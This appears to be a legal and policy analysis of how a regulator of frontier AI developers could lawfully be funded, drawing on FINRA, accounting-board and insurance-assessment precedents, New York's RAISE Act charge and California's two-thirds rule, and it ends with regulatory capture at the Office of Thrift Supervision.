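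On 17 July Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, according to PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026). The proposed body would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but officials had not decided how to fund it. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX had praised Hassabis's version. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency modelled on the aviation regulator, with power to block a model from its first day.

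The administration then chose a looser arrangement, a voluntary accord that President Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company would set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it. The text allows that Congress might later turn these steps into law. Each company would presumably pay its own auditor, so the accord needs no dues.

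Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. It's a fair question, although her firm sells such audits. Congress faced much the same question in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and created a board to inspect accounting firms.

### How FINRA and the accounting board get their money

FINRA is a nonprofit company that raises more than $1 billion a year, mostly from brokerage firms. Each firm pays an assessment on its gross revenue, a fee for each broker it employs and a small charge on the shares it sells. FINRA also keeps the fines it collects.

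Federal law requires FINRA's charges to be reasonable and fairly divided, but the SEC supervises them more loosely than it does other FINRA rules. Most rules need the SEC's approval before they take effect, but a new fee takes effect as soon as FINRA files it, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend it. The SEC doesn't approve FINRA's budget.

The SEC has tighter control over the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It appoints the board's five members and approves its annual budget, which was about $400 million in 2025. Most of that money comes from an "accounting support fee" that listed companies must by law pay in proportion to their market value. The smallest companies are exempt, and brokerage firms pay a separate share. If a company falls behind, its auditor generally can't sign a clean audit opinion. By statute, the fees are not public money, so the board can spend them without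 an appropriation.

A similar board could oversee the private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act. The developers that hire the verifiers would pay most of the board's costs, just as listed companies pay for the inspection of their auditors.

### Why compulsory dues are public charges

A golf club can set whatever dues it likes because a member who objects can resign, but a brokerage firm can't resign from FINRA and stay in business. Congress made membership of a self-regulatory organisation compulsory for virtually all securities traders in 1983 (Andrews and Morgan 2026, *Brief of Washington Legal Foundation as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner and Vacatur*), so firms have had to pay the dues since then.

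An AI body would reach the same point in Hassabis's second stage. While testing is voluntary, a developer that objects to the dues can release its model without the body's approval. Once every model has to pass, Developer A must pay its $46 million to do business in the United States. The dues are then a public charge in substance, even if a private company collects them. The Supreme Court would probably look past the label, as it did in the health insurance case. Congress should therefore authorise the dues as clearly as it would an assessment by the office itself, and specify who pays, for what, and up to how much.

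Compulsory dues also raise a free speech problem. In *Keller v. State Bar of California* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a bar association could not spend compulsory dues on political causes unrelated to regulating lawyers or improving legal services. In 2001 it struck down a charge that mushroom companies had to pay, mainly to fund advertising. Four years later it upheld a similar charge on cattle sales because the government controlled the advertisements. If an AI body used Developer F's dues to lobby Congress for rules that F opposed, F would have a strong case.

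### What a private body may decide

The main warning comes from *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). A 1935 law let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal, together with miners' representatives, set maximum working hours for everyone else. It taxed coal at 15% and refunded nine-tenths of the tax to producers that accepted the industry's code. The Supreme Court treated the tax as a penalty and called the power over competitors "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Developers A and B earn about 70% of the six companies' revenue, so a two-thirds rule based on revenue would let them write the testing standards for the other four.

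Congress tried again in 1937 with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), even though producers outside the code owed a 19.5% tax, because the commission made the decisions and the industry only assisted it.

*Consumers' Research* applied the same rule to a phone charge. A private nonprofit bills the carriers, collects the payments and projects what the fund will need. Its board represents phone companies and groups that benefit from the fund, and its projections take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. Justice Kagan found that the nonprofit was subordinate to the FCC, which appoints its directors, approves its budget, can revise its projections and hears appeals from its decisions. A private body may therefore calculate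 the charge and send the bills if an agency has the final say on the amount. Justice Jackson, writing only for herself, doubted that private delegation is a distinct constitutional problem.

The horse racing cases show how much depends on whether a government agency has the final say over a private body's rules. In 2020 Congress let a private nonprofit write safety and anti-doping rules for the sport and charge the industry for its costs, under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The federal appeals court in New Orleans struck the arrangement down in 2022 because the FTC couldn't change the nonprofit's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks, and two other appeals courts then sided with the government. The New Orleans court objected again in 2024, this time to the nonprofit's power to enforce the law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider in light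 of *Consumers' Research*.

| | FINRA | Accounting board | Phone fund administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Brokerage firms | Listed companies and brokerage firms | Phone carriers |
| Who has the last word on the charge? | FINRA, unless the SEC steps in | The SEC, through the budget | The FCC |
| Who chooses the directors? | FINRA's members and its board | The SEC | The FCC |

### When directors become federal officers

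Tight agency control answers the delegation objection, but it also makes the private body look like part of the government. If it is, the people who exercise significant power in it are federal officers, and its members can't elect them.

*Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) concerned how much control the president must have over such a body. Congress had declared that the accounting board was not a government agency, but both sides agreed that for constitutional purposes it was. The SEC could remove a board member only for serious misconduct, and the Supreme Court assumed that the president couldn't freely remove the SEC's commissioners either. By five votes to four, the Court held that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It struck down the board members' protection and left the rest of the law in place, including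 the fee that funds the board. It also let the SEC keep appointing the members, because they were lesser officers and the SEC counted as the head of a department.

Chief Justice Roberts distinguished the accounting board from private self-regulatory organisations because the government had created the board and appointed its members. FINRA relies on that distinction because the government doesn't appoint its governors or the hearing officers who decide its disciplinary cases.

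The Supreme Court has since overruled, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the 1935 precedent that let Congress stop the president from firing the heads of independent agencies at will. The ruling probably makes an AI body easier to defend if a removable official supervises it, and harder to defend if Congress creates it to escape the president's control.

### The lawsuits against FINRA

Alpine Securities, a brokerage, has spent four years arguing that FINRA is unconstitutional. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and ordered it to repay more than $2.3 million. The next year FINRA concluded that Alpine had violated an order more than 35,000 times by continuing to charge unreasonable fees, and began an expedited process to expel it, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

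In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit blocked FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the expulsion. Stradley's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* explains that the injunction was based on the limits to delegating government power to private bodies. A firm that FINRA expels loses its business at once, so a review months later may come too late to save it. The majority didn't decide whether the government must appoint FINRA's officials, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). FINRA changed its rules to let the SEC review such expulsions before they take effect. Alpine wanted a broader ruling, but the Supreme Court declined to hear its case in June 2025.

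The case then went back to Judge Beryl Howell in Washington, who had upheld the $100,000 H-1B fee. On 23 April 2026 she ruled for FINRA on seven of Alpine's eight claims. The eighth, over the right to a jury trial, belongs in a federal appeals court, as Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reported. Howell held that FINRA is a private organisation and that "no FINRA employee or board member is an officer of the United States". She relied heavily on the SEC's power to review FINRA's decisions and rewrite its rules. Alpine's lawyer said the firm would appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

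The D.C. Circuit may give an answer sooner in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. William Kielczewski has asked the court to set aside an SEC order that upheld FINRA's discipline against him. The court had not scheduled argument by 22 July 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative public-interest law firm, filed a brief supporting him.

### Would the same objection defeat an AI body?

Zac Morgan, who helped write that brief, applied its argument to AI two weeks later in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026). He argues that FINRA enforces federal law and works as the SEC's "sidekick", yet none of its officials has a constitutional appointment. He concludes that Congress can't create a FINRA for AI because it would have the same defect. The brief warns that if such arrangements were allowed, Congress could replace any agency with a nonprofit. Its example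 is a hypothetical "Federal Trade Corporation" that licenses every company trading across state lines and cancels the licences of those that disobey.

The argument is strongest when applied to hearing officers. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the SEC's in-house judges are federal officers, and one judge in the Alpine case called FINRA's hearing officers "near carbon copies" of them. The argument is weaker as a reason to reject every private body, because much depends on whether the body decides anything by itself. Morgan and his co-author also accept in their brief that an agency can be funded by fees.

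In a paper posted in August, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law takes a middle position on delegating authority to private experts. He thinks the case for it is serious because the government has less AI expertise than the companies, makes rules too slowly and isn't set up to fund the science of testing. He also thinks other countries might accept an independent body's tests more readily than the US government's. But he considers the case incomplete because its advocates may not fully acknowledge the constitutional barriers or the ways such bodies have repeatedly failed, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

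The best way to answer the critics is to require an agency to approve every rule and every budget. The private body would then only recommend, as the coal boards did after 1937, and a properly appointed official would exercise the legal power. FINRA falls short of this standard because its fees take effect before the SEC has approved them, and a law copied from its statute would have the same weakness.

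Supervising the private body would also cost money, because the agency would need its own testers to check 12 test results a year, each within a few weeks. Without them, its approval would be a formality, which is how one lawyer who represents brokers already describes the SEC's review of FINRA. An AI body with a real supervisor would therefore save less public money than its supporters hope. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, argues from the history of financial regulation that such bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

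### Paying for liability protection instead

Congress could avoid most of these problems by making payment optional. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. Certifiers could compete on price and method, with safeguards against competing by lowering standards.

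A developer that declined certification would stay in the legal position it has today and could keep selling its models. A developer that chose certification would therefore be buying a service, and the law on fees and taxes barely applies to that payment. Under the old coal law, by contrast, producers that refused the code owed a heavy new tax. If Congress later raised developers' liability sharply and made certification the only way to avoid it, the payment would look much less voluntary.

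The liability shield creates a separate delegation problem. If a hacker uses a certified model to harm someone, the private certifier's decision could end that person's claim against the developer, even though the person never agreed to the scheme. Congress could reduce the risk by having an agency grant the shield on the certifier's recommendation, and by letting courts withdraw it when a developer has broken the certifier's standards.

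Ball's plan would also raise little money for public oversight. An office could charge certifiers for their licences, but it couldn't count on those fees to pay for reading incident reports or issuing emergency orders, especially if only two of the six developers signed up.

### What a lawful version needs

If Congress still wants a compulsory body, the cases point to these features:

- Congress itself orders developers to pay, as it did for the accounting board, and limits the purposes and the total.
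- A department head approves the budget and the assessments before any bill goes out, and can rewrite the body's rules.
- The same official appoints the directors and can remove them at any time. Conflict-of-interest law would then keep company employees out of most decisions, so the industry seats that Hassabis wants belong on an advisory committee.
- No penalty or refusal to clear a model takes effect until the government has had a chance to review it.
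- The government can sue for unpaid assessments. FINRA can't enforce its fines in federal court and relies on the threat of expulsion, which would be a drastic way to collect a bill from a frontier developer.
- The body can't spend the money on lobbying.

In place of the office's own power to collect, the statute could read:

> (a) The Secretary of Commerce may designate a nonprofit corporation to carry out the testing duties listed in this Act. The Secretary shall appoint its directors and may remove them at any time.
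>
> (b) No rule, budget, assessment, test result or penalty of the corporation has legal effect until the Secretary approves it. The Secretary may change it before approving it.
>
> (c) The corporation shall bill large frontier developers for the assessments that the Secretary has approved, which may not exceed $130 million a year, adjusted for federal pay. The corporation may spend the money only on the duties in subsection (a), and may not spend it on lobbying. The Attorney General may sue a developer for any unpaid amount.
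>
> (d) If the assessments are public money, they are appropriated to the corporation for the duties in subsection (a) until spent.

Paragraph (d) appropriates the assessments in advance because the corporation would probably need an appropriation to spend them if a court decided it was part of the government. Congress can declare that the corporation is private, but a court might disagree, as everyone did about the accounting board in 2010.

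## Draft a charge at state level

New York has enacted a charge much like the one in the model clause, and a government department will collect it. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. From 1 January 2027, it also requires them to pay for the office that administers the Act.

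Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to rewrite it. Her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), announced a new office to receive the incident reports. The rewritten Act put that office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers and already bills insurers for the cost of supervising them.

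### What section 1428 charges for

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), imposes the charge. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York without filing a disclosure statement and "paying the required share". The Department of Financial Services (DFS) assesses these developers "in pro rata shares" for the operating expenses of administering the Act, "including all direct and indirect costs".

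The fee in the July text of the FRONTIER Act covers only "this subsection", meaning the registration list. New York's charge covers "this article", meaning the whole Act. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the office to review incident reports, receive summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models (normally every three months), and publish a yearly report from 2028. The office may also write rules. The choice between "subsection" and "article" therefore decides whether the fee pays for all of this work or only for the registration list.

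### What it leaves open

"Pro rata" means in proportion, but neither section 1428 nor the rest of the AI law specifies in proportion to what. The old insurance law, by contrast, required the state's Insurance Department, which became part of DFS in 2011, to divide its costs among insurers in proportion to the premiums each wrote in New York.

The legislature gave the new office $10.4 million for the fiscal year ending in March 2027. If DFS billed all of it to the six example developers, which are all large enough to owe a share, their bills would depend heavily on the measure used to divide the cost. The last column assumes that A to E each make 8% of their sales in New York and that F, a local company, makes all of its sales there.

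| Developer | Equal shares | By worldwide revenue | By New York revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.73 million | $4.00 million | $3.73 million |
| B | $1.73 million | $3.33 million | $3.10 million |
| C | $1.73 million | $2.00 million | $1.86 million |
| D | $1.73 million | $0.67 million | $0.62 million |
| E | $1.73 million | $0.33 million | $0.31 million |
| F | $1.73 million | $0.07 million | $0.78 million |

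Section 1428 also has no yearly ceiling. In practice the state budget sets one, because New York can't spend money that the legislature hasn't appropriated. But if the legislature adds duties to the Act, the charge to developers will grow without a separate vote. In November, lawmakers were considering a second version of the Act that would require independent audits and give regulators more power over how companies develop models, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). If they put those duties in the same article, section 1428 would cover the cost.

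The penalties may not deter developers from paying late. A developer that doesn't file its statement, or doesn't correct false information in it, owes $1,000 a day. A developer that files but doesn't pay owes "an amount equal to the assessments owed". That could mean a penalty on top of the debt, so that Developer A would pay $8 million instead of $4 million, or only the debt itself, so that A would lose nothing by waiting. The attorney general's larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to missing documents, unreported incidents and false statements, but not to unpaid bills.

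The ban on operating without paying is a much bigger threat, but the Act doesn't give the office a specific power to enforce it. The attorney general could probably ask a court for an injunction under a general state law against repeated illegal acts in business. However, a judge might refuse to shut down a chatbot across New York over a late payment.

The penalty clause also has a drafting error. It applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines, though it does define "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". A court would probably understand what the legislature meant, but a developer could make the office argue the point.

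### How New York is applying it

The office is called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, about 15 weeks before enforcement begins. Gilman is a lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

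DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes the portal, the deadline and the assessments, but gives no rate for the charge. A developer that files on time and hasn't been billed can presumably still operate, because no share is "required" until DFS calculates it.

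DFS has some experience with this, having adopted a rule in 2023 for billing virtual currency companies. The developers have reason to watch how fast the office grows. Acting Superintendent Kaitlin Asrow told legislators in February that the department had tripled the staff of its virtual currency team while she ran it.

DIGIT is small for now. Hochul asked for $21.2 million, and the legislature cut that by about half, according to the New York State Senate's *SFY 2026-27 Adopted Budget Report*. Even the smaller amount may be more than DFS can lawfully bill developers this year, for two reasons.

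The first is timing, because New York's fiscal year began in April 2026, nine months before the Act takes effect. DFS could argue that hiring staff and building the portal were costs of administering the Act. A developer could answer that DFS can't administer obligations that don't exist yet.

DIGIT also has work outside the RAISE Act, which is all that section 1428 pays for. *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* (Asrow, 2026) described it as "a central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance", and *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026) reported that it would oversee the state's AI and digital technology laws generally. If a third of DIGIT's staff time went to other laws, the developers' total should fall from $10.4 million to about $6.9 million. DFS will need timesheets or some other record to show the split.

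### The insurers who paid for other agencies

New York's Appellate Division, Third Department, set a precedent on how far such a charge can extend in *New York Ins. Assn., Inc. v State of New York* (2016). The insurance law, worded almost the same as section 1428, let DFS and its predecessor charge insurers for operating expenses, "including all direct and indirect costs". Insurers paid quarterly bills, followed by a final bill that corrected the year's total.

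In 2008 the legislature began adding other government programmes, most of them run by other agencies, to the department's budget, and insurers' bills rose to cover them. A series of laws then set the total assessment equal to the department's appropriation instead of its actual spending, and let the state move the unused money into its general fund. The state did this six times, moving more than $89 million in total.

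A trade association and six insurers sued and lost on every claim. They had argued that the department exceeded its power, that the programmes turned the assessment into a tax, and that the transfers took their property without compensation.

The court's test differs slightly from the federal one. Whatever its label, a charge is a tax if the money isn't reasonably necessary for the agency's regulatory purposes, or if it doesn't primarily or proportionally benefit the regulated firms. The state submitted sworn statements from programme employees explaining what each programme was for and how it helped the department regulate. The insurers didn't produce evidence that put those statements in doubt, so the court treated the whole charge as a fee.

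The claim that the department had exceeded its power failed mostly because the insurers brought it too late. They had four months from each quarterly bill to bring that claim, and only the November 2009 bill was recent enough. For that year, the legislature had expressly ordered the department to include the programmes. The property claims failed because an insurer had no right to a refund until the fiscal year ended, and the legislature had cancelled the refunds before then.

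The insurers never argued that the laws moving $89 million into the general fund had themselves imposed an unconstitutional tax, so the court noted in a footnote that it was not deciding that question. The argument might have been their best one, because money that the state collects from insurers and spends on government in general looks very much like a tax under the court's own test.

### What New York could bill to AI developers

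The obvious candidate is the attorney general's new enforcement unit, which Letitia James announced on 17 November to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. The unit is outside DFS, but so were most of the programmes that insurers were charged for. If the legislature put the unit's RAISE Act work into the DFS budget, the 2016 decision would help the state a great deal. Without such a law, a developer could object that section 1428 covers only the cost of *administering* the Act, and that bringing lawsuits is the attorney general's job.

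Research spending would be harder to justify. Hochul has launched an AI research centre at the state university in Binghamton with $55 million in funding, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). If the state added the centre's cost to the developers' bill, it would need to show that DIGIT reasonably needs the centre's research to regulate frontier models. A centre that studies AI for crop yields wouldn't meet that test. Six developers with good lawyers would probably contest the state's evidence more carefully than the insurers did.

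Section 1428 gives developers less protection than the insurers had at the start, because it lacks the insurance law's requirement to refund or credit any overpayment. If DFS collects $10 million and spends $7 million, a developer would have to argue that a charge to "defray" expenses can't exceed them. That is a sensible reading, but it would take a lawsuit to establish, and the developer would have four months to challenge each bill.

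### California's two-thirds rule

A drafter can't simply copy New York's clause into California law. In 1997 California's supreme court let the state charge paint companies for a programme that helped children exposed to lead, though the legislature had passed the charge by a simple majority. Voters tightened the rules in 2010 with Proposition 26, which defines almost any charge the state imposes as a tax. A law that makes any taxpayer pay a higher tax needs two-thirds of both houses, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate.

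Of the five exceptions, the useful one for a regulator covers reasonable costs "incident to issuing licenses and permits, performing investigations, inspections, and audits", along with the administrative enforcement that follows. Inspecting a developer clearly fits this exception, and reading incident reports might count as investigation. Writing rules and publishing a yearly report on AI safety aren't on the list, so charging for "all direct and indirect costs", as New York does, would invite a challenge to at least part of the bill.

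California also has to prove that the charge is no higher than necessary and that each payer's share bears a fair or reasonable relationship to the burden it creates or the benefit it gets. Allocating costs by revenue would therefore need some evidence that companies with more revenue cause more work. Charging by examination hours would be easier to defend.

Early drafts of California's SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 AI safety bill, would have created a Frontier Model Division to supervise developers and allowed it to charge them fees up to its reasonable costs. The fees would have gone into a fund that the division could spend only with the legislature's approval. AI companies, including Anthropic, objected to the new regulator, and in August 2024 Wiener removed the division and its fee. The bill then passed the Assembly with fewer than 50 votes, which would have been too few if it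 had included a fee that a court later ruled was a tax. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 without a new regulator or any charge on developers. Incident reports go to the state's existing Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general enforces the law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the safety frameworks and transparency reports required by the two states as identical. New York will charge developers for the cost of reviewing what they submit, which California will leave to taxpayers.

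### Charging companies from other states

Federal law limits both approaches. Courts read Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce as also stopping states from discriminating against that commerce or burdening it unduly, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this the dormant Commerce Clause. Under a 1977 Supreme Court decision, a state can tax interstate business only if the business has a substantial connection with the state and the tax is fairly apportioned, doesn't discriminate, and is fairly related to what the state provides. The test for a fee is similar but looser. The charge should roughly reflect the payer's use of the service and shouldn't be excessive.

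The easiest requirement to meet is a connection between the company and the state. Since 2018 the Supreme Court has not required a company to have an office or staff in a state before the state can tax its sales there, and every big chatbot has customers in New York.

New York doesn't specify how its charge would be measured, which could make the charge vulnerable on apportionment. In 1987 the Court struck down Pennsylvania's flat yearly charges on trucks. Trucks from other states drove fewer miles in Pennsylvania, so they paid about five times as much per mile as local ones. The Court reasoned that if every state did the same, a truck crossing the country would pay 50 flat charges while a local truck paid one.

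Equal shares of DIGIT's budget would have the same flaw. A developer selling nationwide would owe $1.73 million in each state that copied New York, while F would owe it once. Dividing by worldwide revenue is better, but it also favours F, which would pay only $67,000 because it makes a much larger share of its sales in New York than the others do. New York revenue is the safest base, because if every state charged on its own in-state revenue, each sale would count once. But F's bill would be almost 12 times as high as under worldwide revenue, which may make a state legislature hesitate to choose it.

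New York has a partial defence whichever charge it picks. In 2005 the Supreme Court upheld Michigan's flat $100 yearly fee on trucks that carried goods between places within the state, because the fee fell only on local activity. DFS could argue that it charges for regulating what models do in New York. But that argument is weaker for AI than for trucks, because the Act also regulates frameworks and incidents that are the same in every state.

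Another weakness is that the Act exempts academic research only at accredited colleges and universities "in New York State". A large university elsewhere can easily have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. If it trained a model above the compute threshold and let New Yorkers use it, it would owe a share, while a university in Manhattan doing the same research would not. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down a Maine tax exemption that favoured charities serving mainly local people, and the same reasoning would apply here. The problem may never matter, since no university is likely to train such a model soon, but the legislature could fix it by deleting "in New York State".

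If several states charge the same developers, it could cause political trouble even if each charge is lawful. Illinois has its own AI safety law, SB 315, which starts in 2027. If every state with such a law billed for its own office, a developer would pay several offices to read the same incident report.

### Two federal statutes that depend on the label

The Internet Tax Freedom Act bars states from taxing internet access and from imposing "discriminatory" taxes on electronic commerce, meaning taxes that don't apply to similar goods or services sold in other ways. The Act exempts fees for a specific privilege, service or benefit. New York can argue that its charge is a fee for a privilege, because section 1428 bans developers from operating without paying it. A developer would reply that the ban only enforces the charge and gives the developer nothing.

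A state token tax like the one Tom Steyer proposed in California would be at much greater legal risk. It is plainly a tax, and it would apply to an answer from a chatbot but not to the same answer from a paid human adviser. The state would have to persuade a court that the two services aren't similar.

By contrast, a state charge is better protected from federal injunctions if it is a tax. The Tax Injunction Act stops federal district courts from blocking a state tax if the taxpayer has an adequate remedy in state court. Here too, courts look at a charge's substance and not just its label. In 1992 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, held that a federal court could hear a challenge to a Puerto Rico charge of 3% of a mobile phone company's gross receipts. He considered the charge a fee because the money went into a special fund to pay for regulating the companies that paid it.

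New York's assessment looks a lot like that one. A drafter can therefore rarely have both protections. If the charge is a fee, it is probably outside the Internet Tax Freedom Act, but Developer A could ask a federal judge to stop it before paying. If it is a tax, A would usually have to go through the state courts, where it could argue that the tax discriminates against online business.

### Washington's campaign against state AI laws

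On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy, including on interstate commerce grounds. It also told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the department found onerous. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

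An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress can override one, and so can a federal agency if Congress has given it that power. The task force still has to win in court, where one of its likely arguments has become harder to make. In 2023 the Supreme Court refused to strike down a state law merely because it affects business elsewhere. It upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farms were in other states.

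Unlike the developers, the Justice Department's task force could challenge New York's charge in federal court even if a judge considered it a tax, because the Tax Injunction Act doesn't bar suits by the federal government.

Spangler's September article, which covers both the order and the new office, reports no lawsuit against the RAISE Act. The first invoices could prompt one, because a developer that has been billed has an obvious injury to sue over. Most developers would probably still hesitate. For a company with $60 billion in revenue, the bad publicity from challenging a $4 million bill would outweigh the savings, and the real target of the suit would be the Act's other duties.

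The Act prepares for a federal law in one respect. DIGIT can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is as strict as New York's, and a developer that follows it then only has to send DIGIT a copy of each report. This would reduce the office's work, but developers' bills under section 1428 would fall only if DFS passed on the savings.

### A clause for a state

A state that wants New York's charge without its gaps could write:

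> (a) Each fiscal year the department shall assess large frontier developers for the reasonable costs of administering this Act. The total may not exceed the amount appropriated for those costs.
>
> (b) Another agency's costs count only if that agency incurred them enforcing this Act.
>
> (c) The department shall divide the total in proportion to each developer's revenue in the previous calendar year from AI models and services sold to customers in this state. A developer with no such revenue owes $20,000, which the department shall subtract from the total.
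>
> (d) Within 90 days after the fiscal year ends, the department shall refund any excess.
>
> (e) A developer that pays late owes interest of 1 percent a month.

Paragraph (c) needs the minimum because a company could train a dangerous model in the state and sell nothing there. A flat charge has a milder form of the problem with Pennsylvania's truck charges, but $20,000 is small enough for the state to defend as the cost of handling one company's filings.

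Paragraph (b) would let New York bill for part of the attorney general's unit but not for the research centre. In California, the whole clause would need a two-thirds vote unless the legislature both replaced "administering this Act" with the narrower list in Proposition 26 and allocated the total by hours of inspection instead of revenue.

Paragraph (d) is the least secure because a later legislature could cancel the refund partway through the year and keep the money, as New York's did with the insurers.

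## Protect the regulator from the firms that pay for it

From January, New York's DIGIT will bill the same companies whose incident reports it has to judge. Even a lawful charge can leave a regulator reluctant to act against the firms that pay it. Bank and drug regulators have faced this problem for decades, and economists have measured some of its effects. The evidence is mixed, partly because regulators that collect no fees can be weak too.

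### How money can bend a regulator

The most obvious danger is that a firm will leave and stop paying. If firms can switch regulators, a strict agency loses income to a lenient one. A frontier developer might also move its work abroad.

Firms can also bargain without threatening to leave, as drug companies do when they negotiate the FDA's performance goals. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, objects that the FDA then reports to companies on how it spent the fees and whether it met its deadlines, which the institute says weakens the agency and gives the industry leverage. The institute cites a 2022 estimate that fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work. That probably refers to drug regulation only, since Congress still gives the FDA billions of dollars a year.

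Relying on one or two firms for funding is a problem even when those firms can't relocate. Developers A and B would supply 71% of the example office's budget. If both withheld payment during a dispute, the office would have to worry about payroll while deciding whether to suspend their models.

A regulator may also come to want the industry to grow. Suppose Congress fixed the charge at 77 cents per $1,000 of revenue, and the office then suspended a model that brought in half of A's revenue. The office would lose $23 million a year. The model clause avoids this because it bases the total charge on the office's costs, not the industry's sales.

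### The thrift regulator and its largest bank

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised American savings banks, known as thrifts, until Congress abolished it after the 2008 financial crisis. Fees assessed on the thrifts funded the agency. The largest thrift, Washington Mutual, had $300 billion in assets and paid 12% to 15% of the agency's budget, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' hearing record, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010). The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* puts Washington Mutual's fees at $30 million a year or more.

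OTS examiners criticised Washington Mutual's lending standards every year from 2004 to 2008, and identified more than 500 serious deficiencies in its operations. Each year the bank promised to improve and didn't. In a 2007 email about a lunch with the bank's chief executive, the OTS director, John Reich, told his staff, "He is my largest constituent." The agency took its first formal enforcement action on 7 September 2008, and the bank failed on 25 September.

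The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, wanted to be tougher on the bank. OTS kept the FDIC's examiner away from the bank's loan files and resisted the FDIC's calls for a lower rating. On 18 September the FDIC downgraded the bank on its own, and OTS followed the same day. Banks pay for the FDIC too, through insurance premiums. But its fund held only about $45 billion, and the failure of a $300 billion bank could have emptied it. This gave the FDIC a financial reason to act early, while OTS had a financial reason to wait.

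OTS also gained a large fee payer from a stricter regulator. In October 2006 the federal bank regulators issued joint guidance on risky mortgages. Washington Mutual calculated that complying would cut its lending by a third. The other agencies told their banks to comply promptly, but OTS gave thrifts more time. A month after the guidance came out, the mortgage lender Countrywide announced that it would leave the OCC and move $88.9 billion in assets to a thrift charter. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* reported that some people considered OTS the more tolerant regulator. Countrywide's chairman, Angelo Mozilo, said the change matched the company's supervision to its strategy, according to National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Thrift Conversion OK'd*. The switch took effect on 12 March 2007. An OTS official later said the agency had warned Countrywide not to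 expect easier treatment.

The Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction*, a 2009 report by a consumer group, blames fees for weak supervision at both OTS and the OCC, because a bank that changed charters took its fees with it. The records also support other explanations. The OTS examiner in charge of Washington Mutual wrote that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" a bank that wasn't losing money. Enthusiasm for light regulation also extended beyond the agencies funded by assessments. ProPublica's *Banks' Favorite Toothless Regulator* describes a 2003 photograph in which the heads of OTS and the FDIC posed with banking representatives, and the OTS chief held a chainsaw. The OCC, which was also funded by assessments, had moved against reckless subprime lending in late 2005, before it lost Countrywide.

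### Comparing supervisors of similar banks

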